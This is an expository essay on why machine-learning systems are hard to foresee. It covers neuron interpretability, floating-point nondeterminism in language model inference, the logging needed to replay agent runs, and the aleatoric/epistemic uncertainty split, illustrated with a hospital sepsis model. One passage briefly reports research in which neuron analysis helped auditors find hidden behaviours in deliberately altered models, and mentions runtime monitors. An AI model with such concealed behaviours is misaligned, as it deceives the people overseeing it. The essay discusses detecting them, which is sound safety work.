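Some strange errors occur without an attacker. In *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, Ratti (2026) gives the example of a network that classifies medical images as cancer or non-cancer using non-medical information accidentally left in the images. He says such shortcuts are hard to anticipate because often nobody can put into human concepts what the network relies on. The kidney models were a lucky case because they had learned when staff order tests, and people already have a concept for time of day.

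### Can anyone read the parts?

If people could name what each part of a network responds to, they might find shortcuts before those shortcuts affect a patient. Humphreys doubts that they can. Ratti explains Humphreys's notion of *representational opacity*, which covers both how a network builds its model of the data and what the finished model contains. Humphreys describes the contents as implicit, meaning people have to infer what they refer to, and distributed, meaning they are spread over many units. Ratti contrasts this with older practice in psychiatry, where specialists choose measurements such as cortical thickness and know what each number means because they defined it.

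For several years the evidence seemed to support Humphreys. Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron, or unit, is not a natural thing for people to study, because many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. The usual example was a neuron in the image network Inception v1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation, superposition, was that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neuron for several concepts. With two neurons, it could mark a cat by switching on the first, a boat by switching on the second, and a banknote by switching on both. This works as long as cats and boats seldom appear together, but nobody can tell from the first neuron alone whether the picture shows a cat or a banknote. Researchers responded by training a second model to separate the concepts that shared neurons in the first.

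In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who helped find that early evidence and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that he and others had misread it. The neuron for cats and cars was responding to a V shape that both have, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata attributes the messy last layer of Inception v1 to the network's design. He retrained the network with later design improvements but the same size and data, and found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. When he gave the network less room, its neurons became coarser, with one neuron covering many kinds of car, but they didn't mix unrelated things.

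From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main function, counting a neuron's positive and negative values separately. About 7% more have two related functions. A neuron that seems to respond to a mixture of things often began with one idea and extended to related ones. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" went on to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls this a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what one counts as a single thing.

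Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, came to a similar view at Anthropic by looking at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron fires for questions about password-cracking software and about the Gospels. In both cases it adds the name "John", for the program John the Ripper and for the evangelist. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally stood for ideas related to the fact. If they are right, a fact can be distributed over many neurons and still be readable, so one of Humphreys's two complaints can hold without the other.

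People can find meaning where there is none. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a study in which scientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent signs of brain activity related to emotion. The paper points out that several popular interpretability methods give plausible explanations even of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. A plausible label is therefore weak evidence, and a better test is whether it predicts anything.

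Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested short written descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. Given a neuron's description, a second model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison. In a harder test, they switched a neuron off, which made the Qwen model's predictions worse, and then filled in values that the second model had guessed from the description. This undid 73% of the damage that such a repair could undo. They add that some neurons do mix unrelated things.

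*Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be true because they measure different things. A person can know what most of the parts respond to but understand very little of what they do together. Cammarata himself says it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

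### What readable parts would let a user foresee

The toy alert shows that a person can understand every unit in a model without being able to foresee its output. One unit doubles its input, and the other measures how far the input exceeds a half. Someone who knows this still has to do the arithmetic, or know the trick, to tell whether a patient at 0.301 will set off the ten-layer version.

A large model does far more arithmetic than a person could readily follow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 language models need for each token (a word or piece of a word) to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Larger models need more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rises from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest, while the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%. At one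 second per neuron, someone who could read all the neurons the largest model needs would take more than three days without sleep to follow a single token.

Readable parts would be more useful for foreseeing kinds of mistakes. If an engineer found a neuron in the sepsis model that responded to blood tests ordered at night, she could suspect a shortcut, even if she hadn't thought of the time of day beforehand. She could then change the recorded times and see what happened to the scores. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that neurons helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours in deliberately altered models. Neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

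Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly at a full understanding of how networks work. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), it has shifted towards work that could help with safety within about 18 months, including investigations of why a model misbehaved and monitors that inspect its internal activity while it runs. Such a monitor on the sepsis system might have shown that a neuron for fever barely responded to the man's temperature. But it could have shown this only after that night's measurements came in, which might have been soon enough to help the nurse but too late to help the hospital decide whether to buy the system.

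## Whether the system's randomness is real

The hospital's engineers could repeat that night's run and get 0.2 again. With a language model they might not have been able to, because the same chatbot often gives different answers to the same question. The uncertainty about an answer was epistemic if something determined the answer in advance, but if nothing did, nobody could have foreseen it, however well they knew the system.

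### From scores to a chosen word

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a procedure called the decoder picks one to add to the text. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example of one step, in which a customer-service program handling a refund dispute has four possible tokens. They stand for looking up the order, passing the case to a person, asking a question and refusing, and their scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1 and −1.

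A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of a token = e^(its score) ÷ the sum of e^(score) over all tokens

Here e is about 2.718. The four powers are about 12.18, 3.86, 2.72 and 0.37. They add up to about 19.13, so the probabilities are 63.7%, 20.2%, 14.2% and 1.9%. Before this calculation, the program divides every score by a setting called the temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of looking up the order rises to 86.9%, and at 2 it falls to 45.3%. Dividing by 0 is impossible, so programs usually handle a temperature of 0 by always choosing the token with the highest score.

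At other temperatures the decoder chooses a token by sampling. It divides the interval from 0 to 1 into ranges, each as long as one token's probability. The token for looking up the order covers 0 to 0.637, the token for passing the case on covers 0.637 to 0.839, and so on. The decoder then gets a number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose range contains it.

That number usually comes from a pseudo-random number generator, a program that follows a fixed rule. A tiny one might multiply its current state by 5, add 3, keep the remainder after dividing by 16, and divide that remainder by 16 to get the draw. From a seed of 7, it gets 38, then a remainder of 6 and a draw of 0.375, so the program looks up the order. From a seed of 8, it gets 43, then a remainder of 11 and a draw of 0.6875, so the case goes to a person. Real generators have far more states and their draws look patternless,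 but they also follow fixed rules.

Hydari and Iqbal point out that the output, which looks like chance to the customer, is a function of the weights, the text so far, the decoder's settings, the generator's state and the numerical conditions of the run. In their proof, two copies of a model that match in all these respects calculate the same probabilities, get the same draw and pick the same token. They then begin the next step with the same text and the same generator state, so they agree at every later step too. The sampled token is therefore more like Spiegelhalter's covered coin than like a coin in the air, because the generator's state already determines the next draw, even though nobody has looked at it.

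### Different answers with sampling switched off

At a temperature of 0, a language model doesn't pick its tokens at random, so the same question should always get the same answer. Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab tested a large open model for *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), giving it the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 as "New York City".

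Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4, 4 and 4, which come to exactly 1,012. If it adds them in sequence, 1,004 rounds to 1,000, and the same happens with each later 4, so the total is 1,000. If it adds them in pairs, the first pair gives 1,000 and the second gives 8, and their sum of 1,008 rounds to 1,010.

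*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains why the order of addition changes. A server handles several users' requests together in a batch. When a request is alone, the chip may split its sums between two processors to keep both busy, which amounts to adding in pairs. With four requests, each processor can take whole requests and add their numbers in sequence. The same question can therefore get slightly different scores depending on how many other people are using the server.

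A popular explanation had been that the order of addition depends on which processor happens to finish first. He and colleagues reject this for the calculations that typically produce an answer. When they repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip, they got exactly the same result every time. They then replaced the model's routines with ones that add in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

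A model's output can also depend on the hardware. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models with sampling off on 12 set-ups, which combined two types of chip, two numbers of chips and three batch sizes. In the worst case, one model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the set-ups, but the set has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 1 point, even though its text differed between set-ups on over 90% of the problems. Some of this stability may come from gains on some problems cancelling out losses on others.

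These figures are for BF16, a common format that stores each number in 16 bits. With 32-bit numbers, which keep more digits, the variation on the 30 problems disappeared, and the text differed for only 2.2% of the 500.

### A near-tie on a busy night

Rounding changes the choice of token only when two tokens are nearly tied. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) compared a small model's token choices when it processed a text alone and in a batch of 32. Of 32,640 choices, 62 changed, and all 62 were among the 4.3% in which the top two scores were less than 0.05 apart. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% on one setup, but "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% on another.

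Suppose the hospital adds an agent, meaning a program in which a language model chooses actions as well as words. It reads each patient's chart and can page a doctor. At one step, the next token will be either "page" or "wait", and each score is the sum of four numbers, again rounded to three digits:

| Token | Numbers to add | Total in pairs (server quiet) | Total in sequence (server busy) |
|---|---|---|---|
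| page | 1.00, 0.004, 0.004, 0.004 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| wait | 1.01, −0.004, −0.004, −0.004 | 1.00 | 1.01 |

The patient's measurements are the same on a quiet night and a busy one. On the quiet night, the agent pages a doctor, who orders a blood test, and the result is added to the text the agent works from. On the busy night, the agent waits and adds a note that the patient is stable. An hour later it reads that note, which makes it more likely to wait again. Rounding to three digits is cruder than what most chips do throughout a calculation, but not absurdly so, since the BF16 format stores 1.00012 as 1.

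*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of a coding agent on the same task, changing part of a widely used web framework, with the temperature at 0. The first 93 tokens were identical. Then one run continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file, put its change in the wrong place and failed. The second searched a whole directory, found the right place and succeeded. Neither run had used a tool before they split, so tool output cannot explain the difference.

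Across 60,000 attempts by various agents at a set of 500 tasks, an agent's success rate could differ by 2.2 to 6 percentage points from one pass through the tasks to another. Setting the temperature to 0 didn't reduce the spread. With sampling on, one agent solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt. In five attempts, it would solve 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time. So for more than a third of the tasks, five attempts would include both successes and failures.

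Other agents vary less from run to run. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* tested four models on 20 questions, five times each at temperature 0. The 2026 paper reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro took the same sequence of actions every time, while Llama 3.1 70B averaged 2.3 different sequences per question. A hospital would have to measure how much its own agent varies on the service it uses.

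### What it takes to repeat a run

If the agent waits and the patient dies, investigators will want to know what it read and did. They can find this in a good log without rerunning the agent. They may also want to know whether the agent would have paged a doctor if the temperature reading had been a degree higher. To find out, they have to rerun the agent with only that reading changed. If the batch size changes as well, they can't tell which change made the difference.

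Several recent papers set out what they would need to keep:

| Part of the run | What to record |
|---|---|
| Model | The exact version of the weights |
| Text | Everything the model received, including hidden instructions, retrieved documents and descriptions of its tools |
| Choice of tokens | The temperature and other settings, and the state of the random-number generator |
| Arithmetic | The type and number of chips, the number format, the software versions and the batch |
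| Agent program | The rules for turning text into actions, for retrying and for stopping |
| Outside world | The time, the contents of databases and files, and every response from a tool |

A provider may put a different model behind the same name, so the auditing tool in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) logs both the model the researcher requested and the one the provider reports. A setting may also not take full effect. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, over 99% of Gemini's runs were at first identical at a temperature of 0.7, because the service didn't fully apply the temperature until the researchers changed another setting.

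Investigators also cannot simply play back the old responses from the agent's tools. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) points out that an agent may ask a different question the second time, one whose answer was never recorded. So the investigators need a copy of the hospital's records as they stood that night, or a rule for dealing with new questions.

When another company hosts the model, the hospital usually can't control the batch or the chips. *Pollard* (2026), which describes a system for controlling and replaying agents, therefore treats a rerun on a hosted model as a new experiment, not an exact replay. The log from such a system is still much closer to the flight recorder that Schliesser finds missing, though it records what the agent read and did but not why its weights favoured "wait".

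Making answers exactly repeatable also slows the server. In a test by Thinking Machines Lab, a server took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests normally, 55 seconds with the first version of the fixed-order routines and 42 seconds after some improvement. Zhao and colleagues found that such routines could cut the amount of text a server produces per second by up to 74%. Their own method processes each prompt alone and then fills every batch up to the same size with dummy entries, so the normal fast routines always add in the same order. It produced 15% to 324% more text per second than the fixed-order routines. It works best on busy servers, because a request that arrives alone must be processed with a batch full of dummy entries. It guarantees the same answer only on the same hardware and software.

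*MarginGate* (2026) takes another approach, rechecking only the steps where the top two tokens are nearly tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty report that this meant rechecking about 19% of steps for one model. They also tried training a model to produce fewer near-ties. The share of its answers that changed with the batch fell from 53.8% to 38.1%, but its accuracy on school mathematics problems also fell, from 35.9% to 33.1%.

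Rebuilding the model itself would be harder still. In *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, Hatta (2026) notes that the finished weights depend on the training code and data, the settings, the software, the hardware and the sequence of random numbers drawn during training. When many machines share the work, the seed alone doesn't fix that sequence, because the sequence also depends on how the machines schedule the work.

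### The case for calling language models indeterministic

In *Indeterminism in Large Language Models*, Karelin, Nakajima and colleagues argue that this variation reflects an "intrinsic indeterminism" in language models, which comes from rounding, from the arbitrary order in which many processors carry out their work, and from the way deep networks amplify tiny differences. They conclude that each run is "fundamentally irrepeatable", which they consider a lifelike property, and suggest that this might help explain why the models are so capable.

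This argument depends on the order of execution being truly arbitrary, because neither rounding nor amplification is random by itself. The same numbers added in the same order always round to the same total. The population formula that Stein and Raidl use amplifies small differences, but it always gives the same result from the same starting number. For the usual calculations, experiments suggest that the order isn't arbitrary. When Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty ran each text alone a second time, no choices changed. Their batches of 16, 32 and 64 gave exactly the same statistics, as we would expect if the software used one order of addition for all three. They conclude that the variation comes from a small set of arithmetic paths and isn't random.

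Karelin and colleagues are more convincing when they say that perfect synchrony may be impractical for a model spread over thousands of devices. Some chip routines do depend on which processor finishes first. But they also acknowledge that people can trace where the variation comes from, and that deterministic methods exist, though they are usually slower. If engineers can remove the variation by accepting a slower server, it isn't intrinsic to language models.

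The link to capability is also weak. Randomness does help some models. One of the coding agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 31.4% of tasks with sampling on and 20.4% at a temperature of 0. But this was ordinary sampling, which works from a seed, so an engineer could record the seed and repeat the successful run exactly. Karelin and colleagues themselves propose that randomness counts as constructive only if removing it would change how the system behaves. By that test, the benefit of sampling does not support indeterminism.

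Part of the disagreement is about what counts as the same input. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, ask whether the input includes the whole state of the system, such as the type of chip and the other requests in the batch. For the person who typed the question, the input is only the question, and the answer varies unpredictably. An operator who can see the whole batch can count it as part of the input and predict the answer from it. The user's uncertainty is therefore epistemic, because it comes from not having the information the operator has. The number of people who will use the server at two in the morning may still be undetermined the evening before, but that randomness would come from what people do, and the model would only pass it on.

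Joshi and colleagues object to deterministic operation for a different reason. They say that language models implement probability distributions, not fixed functions. This contrast is misleading, because a fixed function can return a list of probabilities, and they later describe models that way. They are more convincing when they warn that repeatable answers can hide what the model would do with other seeds. Rare but dangerous outputs may appear only after many samples, so a hospital that tests its agent on one seed may miss them.

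### Physical noise and the patient's future

A developer who wanted real indeterminacy could replace the pseudo-random generator with a device that measures physical noise, such as which way single photons go at a half-silvered mirror. According to Hydari and Iqbal, decoders typically don't draw their numbers this way. Physical noise can still affect the numbers through the seed, because many programs get their seed from the operating system, which may mix in the timing of physical events. Whether any of this noise is indeterminate depends on the physics, and interpretations of quantum mechanics differ on whether anything determines in advance which way a photon will go.

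If nothing determines the device's number in advance, then at six in the evening there may be no fact about which token the system will choose at two in the morning. Once the device produces its number, there is such a fact, and if the number is logged, engineers can repeat the run like any other. A good pseudo-random generator would give practically the same mix of answers, so nobody at the hospital could tell from the outputs which kind of device was inside. It is hard to see why the kind of device should change what the family is told about why the agent waited.

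Chance may also lie in what the system predicts. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) says that language is too complex and context-dependent for a model to predict the next token with certainty, so a model gives probabilities. The sepsis system does something similar when it scores a patient. But if the man's future was still open that evening, the chance was in his body, and his measurements and the system's weights determined his score. Conversely, a program that picks its output at random can answer a question about a settled fact, such as where Feynman was born.

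### Alternatives open to an agent

In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2024) argues that a system can have real alternatives even if its machinery is deterministic. On his account, an entity has free will if it acts on something like beliefs and goals, has alternatives to choose from, and controls its actions through those beliefs and goals. The second condition seems to rule out computers, because a computer's exact state at one moment determines what it does next.

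List replies that what is possible depends on the level at which we describe the system. Suppose we describe the toy customer-service program as an agent that wants to resolve a dispute, has read the refund policy, and can either look up the order or pass the case on. This description is true whether the generator's state is 7 or 8, so it leaves both actions possible. Only one is possible once we add the generator's state to the description. List thinks that possibility at the agent level is what matters for free will, as long as we can't adequately explain what the system does without treating it as an agent. Thermostats and chess computers fail that condition, because a mechanical description explains them just as well. The sepsis score would presumably fail it too.

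A single number in the machine, the generator's state, settles what the program will do, so anyone who looked it up could predict the outcome. One could therefore object that the program's alternatives only reflect our ignorance. List would disagree because he thinks people can have alternatives even when others can predict what they will do. Someone's friends may know that she dislikes alcohol and correctly predict what she will order at a bar, but she still chooses her drink. He may be right about choice, but the alternatives he describes are not indeterminacy in the sense that no knowledge could settle the outcome. His argument is relevant instead to whether an AI system could be a candidate for moral responsibility, for which he considers free will necessary but not sufficient.

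### Cases with no correct label

Even if the hospital logs everything and can repeat every run exactly, it may be unable to tell whether the sepsis system was wrong about a patient.

The definition of sepsis that an international task force published in 2016 requires organ dysfunction, which doctors usually identify by a rise of at least two points on a scale that grades six organ systems. At 3 p.m., the system might give a patient a low score for developing sepsis within twelve hours. He then rises one point on the organ scale at 2 a.m. and another at 5 a.m. By the two-point rule, his sepsis began at 5 a.m., outside the twelve hours, so he doesn't count as a missed case. He would count as one if the task force had settled on a one-point rise. His organs were failing gradually the whole time, and perhaps nothing about them makes either hour the true beginning of his sepsis.

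Whether the score was a mistake may have no answer, unless Williamson is right that vague words have hidden sharp boundaries. Nothing in the computer is indeterminate here. The hospital can adopt the two-point rule and give every patient a label, but a different reasonable rule could change the system's measured accuracy without changing any scores. More blood tests would help if nobody had checked this patient's organs, but every value is already in the chart.

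## How uncertainty is divided and measured

A sepsis model's score of 0.5 could mean that half of the patients with the same measurements develop sepsis. It could also mean that the training records leave it unclear whether nearly all of them do or hardly any. The score alone doesn't show which, so developers try to find out by training several models and checking whether they agree.

### Four models and one patient

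The usual method starts from entropy, which measures how uncertain a prediction is. If a model gives a patient a probability p of developing sepsis, then:

entropy = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

The unit is the bit. Entropy is 1 bit when p is 50%, about 0.08 bits when p is 1% or 99%, and 0 when p is 0% or 100%. With several models, we can take the entropy of their average prediction and split it into two parts:

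entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the separate predictions + mutual information

According to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), this split is standard in tasks such as recognising inputs unlike the training data. Researchers read the average entropy as aleatoric because it is the uncertainty left within each model. They read the mutual information as epistemic because it is how much our uncertainty about the patient would fall, on average, if we learned which model was right.

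| Predictions of the four models | Average | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 1%, 1%, 99%, 99% | 50% | 1 bit | 0.08 bits | 0.92 bits |

In the first row, finding out which model is right wouldn't reduce the uncertainty, because the models all give the same answer. In the second, it would leave only 0.08 bits.

The difference matters even to someone who only plans staffing. Suppose ten patients have these measurements. If each independently has a 50% chance of sepsis, the probability that all ten develop it is about 0.1%. If instead one of the two pairs of models is right about all ten, that probability is about 45%. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) warn engineers in *Aleatory or epistemic?* that epistemic uncertainty can make events depend on one another, and that analysts who misclassify the uncertainty may miss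 this dependence.

### Where the models come from

A Bayesian method assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights and revises these probabilities as records come in. Suppose only two settings remain, both equally probable. The first gives certain patients a 1% chance of sepsis, and the second gives them a 99% chance. If one such patient develops sepsis, the second setting's probability rises to 99%, because it made this outcome 99 times as likely as the first did. The average prediction for the next such patient is then about 98%, and epistemic uncertainty falls from 0.92 to 0.06 bits, just as it would have if the patient had stayed well.

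A real network has too many possible settings of its weights for this calculation, so researchers approximate it. One method, Monte Carlo dropout, runs a single network several times, switching off some of its units at random each time, and treats the results as predictions from different models. Other methods assume a simple bell-shaped distribution around one trained set of weights. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, point out that such approximations often cover only one of the many good solutions that training could have reached.

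A deep ensemble is simpler. Developers train the same network several times with different seeds and treat each trained network as one of the models. But all the members are trained on the same records, so their disagreement doesn't measure how much a different set of patients would have changed the predictions. To measure that as well, Jiménez and colleagues generated 20 artificial datasets and trained ten networks on each. The predictions varied more across all these networks than within an ordinary ensemble.

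Using only a few models also limits how much uncertainty the formula can label epistemic. Suppose three of four models give a patient a 0% chance of sepsis and the fourth gives 1%. All the doubt comes from one model differing from the rest, but the formula labels 80% of it aleatoric. In *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) prove a result for yes-or-no questions which implies that no four predictions with the same total could have a smaller aleatoric part. They warn against treating the two parts as independent when the aleatoric part is 1/N bits or less, where N is the number of models. Larger networks tend to make more confident predictions, so this limit helps explain why the epistemic share shrinks as networks grow. That share was only about 20% for the largest image networks they tested, though adding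 more models to an ensemble raised it.

### When every model makes the same mistake

Suppose four models all predict a 20% risk of sepsis for patients like the man who died, but 80% of such patients develop it. Because the models agree, the epistemic part is 0, and the formula attributes all 0.72 bits of uncertainty to chance.

*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) divides the avoidable error of a typical ensemble member into two parts. The visible part is the improvement from pooling the members' predictions, which reflects how much they disagree. The invisible part is the avoidable error that remains after pooling. For one family of language models, the paper's fitted curves imply that a tenfold increase in size cuts the visible part by about 37% and the invisible part by about 53%. Larger models therefore disagree less, but their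 disagreement accounts for a growing share of their avoidable error. The size of that share depends on an uncertain estimate of how much error even a perfect predictor of text would make.

To save money, developers can build an ensemble by training one model part of the way and then making copies that see the remaining data in different orders. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate that sharing the first half of training removes about 63% of the disagreement that separate runs would show. When they rewarded the members for disagreeing, disagreement grew, but mainly because the individual models got worse.

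Training an ensemble's members separately doesn't solve the problem either. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) reports that even with independently trained members, ensembles predicting a robot's behaviour gave ranges that contained the true value only 15% of the time, when they should have contained it about 68%. *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025) reports that networks for physics calculations shared a bias that no ensemble could remove. Only a network able to represent more complicated functions reduced the bias much.

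A shared mistake can also be mistaken for random variation. Some models predict a quantity and learn its variance from the gaps between their predictions and the actual results. Suppose a model predicts a temperature 1 °C below the true average for some patients, whose actual temperatures vary around that average with a variance of 0.25. The average squared gap is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, so the model learns a variance five times too high.

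Jiménez and colleagues demonstrated this with ten networks and an artificial curve that wiggles sharply where the data contain almost no noise. The networks smoothed over the wiggles. In that region, their aleatoric estimate was too high and their epistemic estimate was low, even though a better model could have removed nearly all the error. A hospital with such estimates might wrongly conclude that it could not reduce the error further. Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating an epistemic estimate as a lower bound and checking for bias separately, for instance by testing on cases not used in training.

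### What the two labels cover

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen call uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatoric if not. Suppose half of the patients with a certain pulse and temperature develop sepsis, and a blood test would identify which half. A model that receives only pulse and temperature has 1 bit of aleatoric uncertainty about whether each of these patients will develop sepsis. Adding the blood test to the model's inputs removes that uncertainty, although the patients are the same.

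Researchers also disagree about how to classify errors that come from an oversimplified model. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) gives the example of a straight line fitted to curved data. Some researchers call the remaining error aleatoric because no amount of data would help a straight line fit better, while others call it epistemic because a curve would fit.

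The split may depend on the model only up to a point. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, give the example of radioactive decay, which standard quantum mechanics treats as irreducibly random, so no richer model could predict when an atom will decay. The formula treats this randomness the same way as a coin toss.

Even for a fixed model, "aleatoric" and "epistemic" each cover several quantities. Suppose someone knows nothing about a coin and considers every bias from 0% to 100% heads equally likely. The average prediction is 50% heads, and the formula divides the 1 bit of uncertainty into 0.72 aleatoric and 0.28 epistemic. But if the coin is Spiegelhalter's two-headed one, enough tosses would remove almost all of that bit, including the part labelled aleatoric.

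The current average entropy is thus only an estimate of the uncertainty that unlimited data would leave. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2025) shows that this estimate can be bad. It also finds that researchers use "aleatoric" for both the estimate and the uncertainty it estimates, as well as for the variability of the training data and of the evaluation data. They use "epistemic" for the mutual information, the reduction in uncertainty that unlimited data would bring, and uncertainty about the weights. These can differ greatly, since very different weights may give the same predictions.

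In engineering, *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* notes that we estimate the chance of strong winds from past records, so even a model of chance rests on limited knowledge and improves with more data.

Another difficulty is that total ignorance about the unknown coin's bias counts as only 0.28 bits of epistemic uncertainty, while knowing that the bias is either 1% or 99% counts as 0.92. Kirchhof and colleagues explain that two opposed models are a nearly maximal case for researchers who define epistemic uncertainty as disagreement, but a nearly minimal one for those who define it by how many models remain plausible. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) splits variance instead of entropy, partly because of this objection. But splitting variance doesn't remove the difficulty, because the epistemic share is still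 only a third for the unknown coin and 96% for the two opposed models.

In practice, the aleatoric and epistemic estimates also tend to rise and fall together. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison of many image classification methods, in which the rank correlation between the two was between 0.8 and 0.999. A value of 1 would mean that both put the images in the same order. The two were also about equally good at detecting unfamiliar images, which epistemic estimates are meant to do, and at predicting where human labellers disagreed, which aleatoric estimates are meant to do. Unfamiliar cases may really be noisier, but a hospital deciding whether to pay for more training records needs estimates that can show one kind of uncertainty as high and the other as low, and the estimates in this comparison rarely did.

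Bickford Smith and colleagues suggest starting from a decision instead, and measuring uncertainty by the expected loss of the best available action. Suppose a missed case of sepsis carries a loss of 10 and an unnecessary call to a doctor a loss of 1. In both rows of the table, the best action is to call, with an expected loss of 0.5. Finding out which model is right would not change this loss in the first row, but would reduce it to about 0.06 in the second, because the nurse would then call only if the 99% models were right. This approach shows the value of better information, though someone must first decide how large a loss to assign to a missed case.

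### A doubt that ordinary data never removes

Researchers often define epistemic uncertainty as the part of uncertainty that more data would remove. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that this definition contradicts the formula. The proof uses an artificial case that is easy to adapt to a hospital.

Suppose all the training records come from adults, and half of the adults with certain measurements develop sepsis. Among children with the same measurements, either all develop sepsis or none do. Both possibilities are equally likely, and the adults' records provide no evidence about which is true. The hospital then admits a child with these measurements.

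The uncertainty about this child is 1 bit. Someone who knew the rule for children could predict the outcome with certainty, so under the formula the aleatoric part is 0 and the whole bit is epistemic. But another million adult records would leave the uncertainty at exactly 1 bit, so under the definition it is not epistemic and must be aleatoric, which contradicts the formula. The record of one earlier child, however, would have removed the uncertainty completely.

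Young concludes that whether we can reduce uncertainty depends on which data we can get. Epistemic uncertainty needs to be divided into the part that more records of the usual kind would remove and the part that only a different kind of record would remove.

Many researchers would reply that they only meant "reducible by some kind of data". Young accepts that this avoids the contradiction, but software often relies on the narrower meaning. In this case, a program that requests more of the usual records when epistemic uncertainty is high would keep requesting records of adults.

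The case is extreme, because real records would probably include a few children. If one record in 10,000 came from a child with these measurements, ordinary collection would eventually settle the question. But on average, 0.9 bits of uncertainty would remain after 1,000 records and 0.37 bits after 10,000, so it would be much quicker to ask a children's hospital for one such record.

An ensemble might not reveal the problem. Young trained groups of eight small networks on a simulated version in which the equivalent of the children's rate was either 10% or 90%. The true epistemic uncertainty was 0.53 bits throughout, but the networks' measured disagreement fell from about 0.33 bits after 10 training steps to 0.0005 bits after 30,000. The two rates were equally likely, so the best single prediction was 50%, and all the networks learned it. They ended up like the four models in the first row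 of the table, whose uncertainty the formula attributes entirely to chance.

These networks learned from many simulated versions of the problem. When developers train models on one fixed set of records, the models may disagree merely because they started with different random weights. In the toy model with weights for pulse and fever, training never changes the fever weight if no patient in the records has a fever. Each model keeps its random starting weight for fever, so the models disagree about the first feverish patient. Doubling the range of the starting weights doubles this disagreement, even though the models have no new information about fever. Young proves a general version of this for linear models.

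*On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) had already warned that a model's confidence means little where it has no training cases. The paper recommended sending any patient with a rare combination of features to a person, however confident the model is. For the child, that would be safer than relying on the ensemble.

### What the user doesn't know about the model

None of these quantities covers the user's uncertainty about what the system will do. If f is a deterministic system and x is a patient's measurements, only one output, f(x), is possible. But a user who knows only K may be unable to tell what it will be. Her uncertainty is the entropy of the output given what she knows:

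H(f(x) | K)

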